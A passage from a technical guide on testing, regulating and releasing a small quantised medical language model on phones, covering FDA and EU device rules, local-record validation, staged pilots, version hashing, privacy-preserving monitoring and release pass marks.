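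The limit of 90 allows for harmless differences between chips. At the 5% rate of changed marks seen in the Nexus test, more than ten marks in 100 would change by chance only about 1% of the time. Clinicians should still read every changed answer.

Heat and low battery slow a phone down but should not alter its arithmetic. If the answers change when the phone is hot, the app may have switched to another processor, a smaller model or a shorter length limit.

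Clinicians should set the time limit for emergency advice before the test. At MedPsy-4B's phone speed of 6.6 tokens per second, a limit of 30 seconds allows about 200 tokens. A model that reasons for 600 tokens first would miss that limit, so the app would need to check for emergencies before the model starts its full answer.

At 105 seconds per answer, the full set of 400 prompts takes nearly 12 hours on each phone, and longer on slow ones. The developer should record the file's checksum, the engine version and every setting with the results, and repeat the test when any of them changes or the phone's operating system gets a major update.

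## Deciding whether the model may be used in care

The file that passed the phone test has only answered messages written for tests. Before anyone relies on it in care, the developer has to state exactly what it is for, find out which laws apply to that use, and try it on real cases in stages that limit the harm from a mistake.

### Start from the intended use

A doctor could use the medical model to draft a discharge note and correct the draft before signing it. A parent could use the same model to decide whether a child's fever can wait until morning. Even if the model made mistakes equally often in both uses, far more of them would go uncorrected when the parent used it.

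Suppose 5% of 10,000 answers contain a harmful mistake. Parents using the assistant have nobody to check its answers, so all 500 mistakes reach them. With the drafting tool, doctors read every draft, so 100 mistakes get through if they catch 80%, or 250 if they are rushed and catch only half. Evidence for the drafting tool must therefore include the share of mistakes that doctors catch on an ordinary working day. For the parents' assistant, the developer has to find out what people do after reading an answer, because advice to go to hospital helps only those who follow it.

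*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and the bias grows when time is short. Omissions are a particular risk in drafted notes. A doctor who writes a note from scratch will probably think of allergies, but one who reads a fluent draft that leaves them out may not notice they are missing.

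| Intended use | Who can catch a mistake | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a discharge note from the record | The clinician who signs it | Invented and missing facts per note, before and after correction |
| Suggest diagnoses to a clinician | The clinician, if there is time to check | Whether clinicians decide better with the suggestions than without them |
| Answer a patient's routine questions | Nobody | Harmful answers per 1,000 real messages, and whether patients understand the advice |
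| Advise a patient whether a symptom is an emergency | Nobody | Missed emergencies, needless referrals, and whether patients follow the advice |

### Decision support in the United States

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, which is not binding, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors, such as a heart trace.
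2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The planned medical model fails the third criterion because software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. Under other policies, the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some software functions it considers low-risk. Advice on whether a seizure needs an ambulance would be hard to present as low-risk.

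Showing the emergency advice to a nurse instead would not exempt it. Advice for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the FDA's fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. A later version that analysed photographs of a rash would also fail the first criterion, even if only doctors used it.

A drafting tool has a better chance of exemption. One of the guidance's examples is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps to help a clinician prepare discharge papers. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain description of the intended users, the required inputs, the development method and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected data. A language model can probably meet these recommendations more easily when it summarises a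 record, because the doctor can compare each statement with its source, while advice that comes only from the model's weights has no source to check.

The FDA has no specific rules for generative AI yet, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the US market uses it in a regulated way. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices (FDA, 2026) and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One idea in the paper is to rate risk partly by how independently a function acts, from giving non-directive information to acting fully autonomously, according to the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). On such a scale, an instruction to call an ambulance would rate higher than general information about fever. But the FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled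 Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change of policy.

The developer cannot rely on the maker of the base model to prove safety and effectiveness. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that, under the paper's proposals, submitting a file about a model to the FDA would not authorise the model for use in any device, and the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate both. Google states that MedGemma 2 is not a medical device, which likewise leaves this work to whoever builds an app on it.

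### Whether a new quantisation or adapter counts as a change

The FDA generally requires a new submission when a change to an authorised device affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the developer can make the changes listed in the plan without another submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) divides the plan into a description of each change, a protocol with tests and acceptance criteria, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The August 2025 reissue keeps these three parts.

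The 2024 text lists types of change that may suit a plan, including retraining on new data of the same kind, support for different hardware or updated operating systems, and certain changes in use, such as for a subgroup of patients. The list does not mention quantisation or adapters. A new adapter fits the description of retraining. A re-quantised file is harder to place, because it involves no new training data. But in Dutta and colleagues' tests, 4-bit quantisation switched roughly one in ten of small models' answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, so a developer cannot assume that the effect on safety is insignificant.

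A plan also makes the acceptance criteria binding. If a re-quantised file fails them and the developer ships it anyway, the FDA would consider that a deviation from the plan, which would generally put the device in breach of US law. The plan must state whether updates are automatic and whether every device gets the same one. An adapter that kept learning from the phone owner's messages would give each phone a different model, and the tests on the shipped file would no longer apply to any of them.

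In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. It has no exemption like the American one for advice that a clinician can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted, it applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028 and changing the device rules, so the developer should confirm the dates in force before planning a launch.

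Great Britain regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been preparing further reforms. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for planned changes to medical devices that use machine learning.

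| Rules | Test for a change | Mention of quantisation or adapters | Sensible reading for the medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or does it affect the intended use? | None among the listed types of planned change | Validate both, and include both in the plan |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Could it affect safety, performance or the conditions of use? | None | Validate both, and ask the notified body before release |
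| EU AI Act | Was it absent from the original assessment, and does it affect compliance or the intended purpose? | None | Describe both in the original assessment |
| MHRA's joint principles | Is it within a specific plan, with evidence that benefits outweigh risks? | None | Validate both, and agree with the MHRA or an approved body on how to treat them |

The last column is an inference from the general tests. Both changes need new testing however the law treats them, because each produces a file whose answers nobody has checked.

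In an FDA submission, the held-out examples that a developer uses to choose a learning rate are called "tuning data", not "validation data" as in machine learning. Test data must be separate from the tuning data and should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data. A random tenth of one textbook collection would not meet that standard.

### What local records showed in a Swiss hospital

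Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French records from Lausanne University Hospital. They gave the models instructions but no worked examples, and did not quantise or fine-tune them. Two were medical models that their makers had already fine-tuned. In the table, F1 combines the share of items a model found with the share of its findings that were right, and 1 is a perfect score.

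| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact planted in two separate sentences | 500 discharge letters | F1 from 0.76 to 0.998 |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 records | Best F1 0.34 |
| Find immune-related side effects of cancer treatment | 400 discharge letters | Best F1 0.35 |
| Translate into English | 20 letters | Invented content in 0 to 11 letters, depending on the model |
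| Summarise for clinicians | 40 letters | Best word-overlap score 0.17, after a penalty for length |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 letters | No model made the letters easier to read |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | Clinicians' ratings stayed below "satisfied" for every model and criterion |

A hospital that tested these models only on looking up a planted fact would not have learned that five of them failed to find any patients' names. The fact was the colour of a dinosaur called Jackson, with the name in one sentence and the colour in another much further on. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always found the colour, but it found none of the patients' names when asked to mark identifying details. Four other models also scored zero on names, and one of those four answered "John Doe" for every record.

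A much smaller French model, fine-tuned on 3,010 documents from the same hospital, scored 0.94 on identifying details. That score and the 0.34 seem to be different kinds of average, but the gap is still wide using a plain mean over the seven categories in the paper's results, which gives 0.90 for the small model and 0.39 for the best language model. It is unclear from the paper whether the 3,687 test records included any of the small model's training documents. Any overlap would favour the small model.

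Medical training gave no general advantage. Meditron3-Phi4, a medical model built on the general model Phi4, invented content in 11 of the 20 translations, compared with 2 for Phi4. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues suggest that specialisation may have weakened skills such as following instructions and working in several languages. They trace Meditron3-Phi4's poor translations to fine-tuning that cut its output to about 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning only on short medical answers could cause a similar fault.

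The study ran every model unquantised, so it did not measure any loss from compression. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones might do better. The samples for written tasks are too small to rank the models, but they can reveal one that is not ready. Repeated, serious mistakes in ten cases are reason enough to stop. Even after ten good answers, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

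The medical model should be tested on the records and the task a clinic would use it for. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues propose defining the task and its possible errors, building a test set from representative local data, and measuring performance, reasoning and safety. They then recommend studying the failures to improve the system.

### From old records to wider release

The small models closest to this one lack prospective evidence, which comes from following patients forward from a tool's first use. Vitabile and colleagues call for prospective testing before their models support real decisions, and Walusimbi and colleagues tested Aletheia's diagnoses on ten written cases. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues describe most current uses of language models in clinical work as retrospective or at the prototype stage. The developer therefore has to collect prospective evidence, starting where a mistake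 cannot hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it can detect | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Past local records | Wrong or invented facts, unfamiliar abbreviations, weak results for one language or patient group | A missed pass mark, or one type of serious mistake that keeps recurring |
| Silent run | Incomplete messages, an unexpected mix of cases, crashes and delays on working days | A missed emergency, or too many unfinished answers |
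| Supervised use | Mistakes that clinicians overlook, extra work, advice that patients misunderstand | Any serious harm linked to an answer, or too few mistakes caught |
| Wider release | Rare harms, new kinds of user, faults on untested phones | A cluster of similar reports, or a sudden shift in referrals |

Past records are quick to use and can include rare conditions, but they contain what staff wrote down, and a patient's first message is usually shorter and vaguer than a clinician's note based on it. For the medical model, the best source would be old messages to a clinic, with what later happened to each patient as the reference.

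In a silent run, the model answers current messages on a study phone while staff handle the same messages as usual, without seeing its answers. The run takes time because emergencies are rare. If 2% of messages are emergencies, the clinic needs about 15,000 messages to collect 300, which takes 75 days at 200 messages a day. Someone outside the treating team should compare the model's answers with the staff's every day, so that a patient still gets help if the model flagged an emergency that staff missed.

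During supervised use, a clinician reads and corrects every answer before the patient sees it. The developer can measure how well this check works by running a separate exercise with invented patients and planting unmarked mistakes in some drafts. If clinicians catch 40 of 50 mistakes, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The developer also needs a comparison group, because complaints could fall after the launch for another reason, such as an extra nurse.

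A successful pilot can still leave rare harms undetected. If one answer in 5,000 causes serious harm, a pilot with 1,000 answers has an 82% chance of including none. It takes about 15,000 answers for a 95% chance of at least one case, and somebody must still notice and report it. The developer should therefore release the model to a few clinics first and add more only after a fixed period of review.

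### Version control and repeat tests

A hash is a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing a single bit of the medical model's 2.6 GB file would give a different hash. The app should compute the file's hash before loading the model for the first time and refuse any file whose hash is not on the approved list.

The hash covers everything in the GGUF file, but not the engine, the sampling settings, the length limit, the confidence cut-off or any chat template that the app uses instead of the built-in one. The release record has to list these too, along with the base model's version, the adapter, the 16-bit merged file and the sample text used for quantisation. Each saved answer should include the number of its release record so that, if a clinician later questions the answer, the developer can rebuild the version that produced it.

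| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model | Everything, including all clinical stages |
| New adapter | Comparison with the previous release, all safety groups, confidence cut-off, phone test, local records and a silent run |
| New quantisation of the same merged model | Comparison with the 16-bit model, all safety groups, confidence cut-off, phone test and local records |
| New engine, chat template or sampling settings | Phone test and all safety groups, plus the confidence cut-off if answers change beyond the noise floor |
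| New phone model or major system update | Phone test |
| New emergency filter | Emergencies, warning signs and harmless messages that sound risky |
| New language, patient group or intended use | Legal review, then everything from local records onwards |

Removing one line from a chat template can affect every reply, so even changes that look small need testing.

A faulty version is harder to withdraw from offline phones, because a recall notice cannot reach them. The app could stop giving medical advice if it has not checked for a recall in 90 days. This would limit how long a dangerous version stays in use, but it would also cut off people who rarely have a connection, whom an offline assistant is meant to help. Clinicians and users should help choose the time limit. After that limit, the app should still show fixed emergency instructions, which do not need the model.

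### Monitoring without collecting conversations

If conversations never leave the phone, the developer cannot read the answers patients receive. The app can still run about 20 fixed test prompts after each update and compare the results with stored ones. This detects a changed engine or a damaged file, but the developer learns nothing from it about the questions people actually ask.

With the user's consent, the phone can also send counts of events such as crashes, unfinished answers, refusals and emergency warnings. Even a count can be sensitive, since an emergency warning suggests that someone was ill. Randomised response hides the individual's answer. Once a week, each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports truthfully whether it showed an emergency warning. If it lands tails, the phone reports "yes" or "no" at random.

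Suppose 4% of phones really showed a warning. The expected share of "yes" reports is

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.27

The developer subtracts 0.25 and doubles the result to recover the 4%. A single "yes" reveals little, because most of them come from the coin, but the coin also makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 phones, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for truthful reports. A rise from 4% to 8% would be obvious, but a rise to 5% could be chance.

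Counts also cannot show whether an answer was right, because a missed emergency looks the same as a routine question in the totals. The developer therefore needs volunteers who agree to let clinicians review their conversations, and a button that lets any user report a single answer after seeing exactly what the app will send. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the clinics should also ask patients who seek care late for a serious illness whether they had used the app.

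The United States has not settled who should do this work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA, in a discussion paper, asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because they see the makers as best equipped to evaluate their tools. That argument is strong for the model file, whose workings a clinic cannot examine, but a clinic is better placed to judge whether its staff have time to check the drafts.

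### A release table for the medical model

The sensible first release is a tool that drafts replies to routine messages, with a clinician checking each one. The app should answer patients directly only after that use has gone well and, where the law treats it as a medical device, after it has the necessary authorisation or certification. The pass marks below are examples. The developer and the clinicians should agree on their own pass marks, including the largest loss they will tolerate, before anyone sees a result, and nobody should sign off a test of their own work.

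| Test | Pass mark set beforehand | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and legal status | A written list of users, patients and excluded uses, and any authorisation or certificate that the law requires | Regulatory lead |
| Shipped file against the 16-bit model | A loss of more than 2 points ruled out, and no more seriously harmful answers than the 16-bit model gives | Independent statistician and clinical safety lead |
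| Emergencies and warning signs | No failures in 300 emergencies, and at most 3 in 300 warning signs | Clinical safety lead |
| Refusals | A loss of more than 5 points against the original chat model ruled out, and harmful answers below a fixed maximum rate | Clinical safety lead |
| Confidence cut-off | The 95% upper limit for wrong answers above the cut-off is at most 5% | Independent statistician |
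| Phone test | All 400 prompts meet their pass marks on every test phone, with emergency advice within 30 seconds | Test engineer who did not build the app |
| Past local records | At most 5 harmful answers in 500 messages, for a true rate of no more than about 2.1% | Clinic's medical director |
| Silent run | No misses in 300 emergencies, and at least 99% of answers complete | Clinic's medical director |
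| Supervised use | No serious harm in 1,000 cases, and clinicians catch at least 90 of 100 planted mistakes | Clinic's medical director and clinical safety lead |
| Withdrawal drill | Connected test phones block a withdrawn version within 24 hours, and offline ones within 90 days | Engineering lead from another team |
| Direct use by patients | Every row above passed again for this use, with a new trial of whether patients understand and follow the advice | Developer's chief executive and clinic's medical director |
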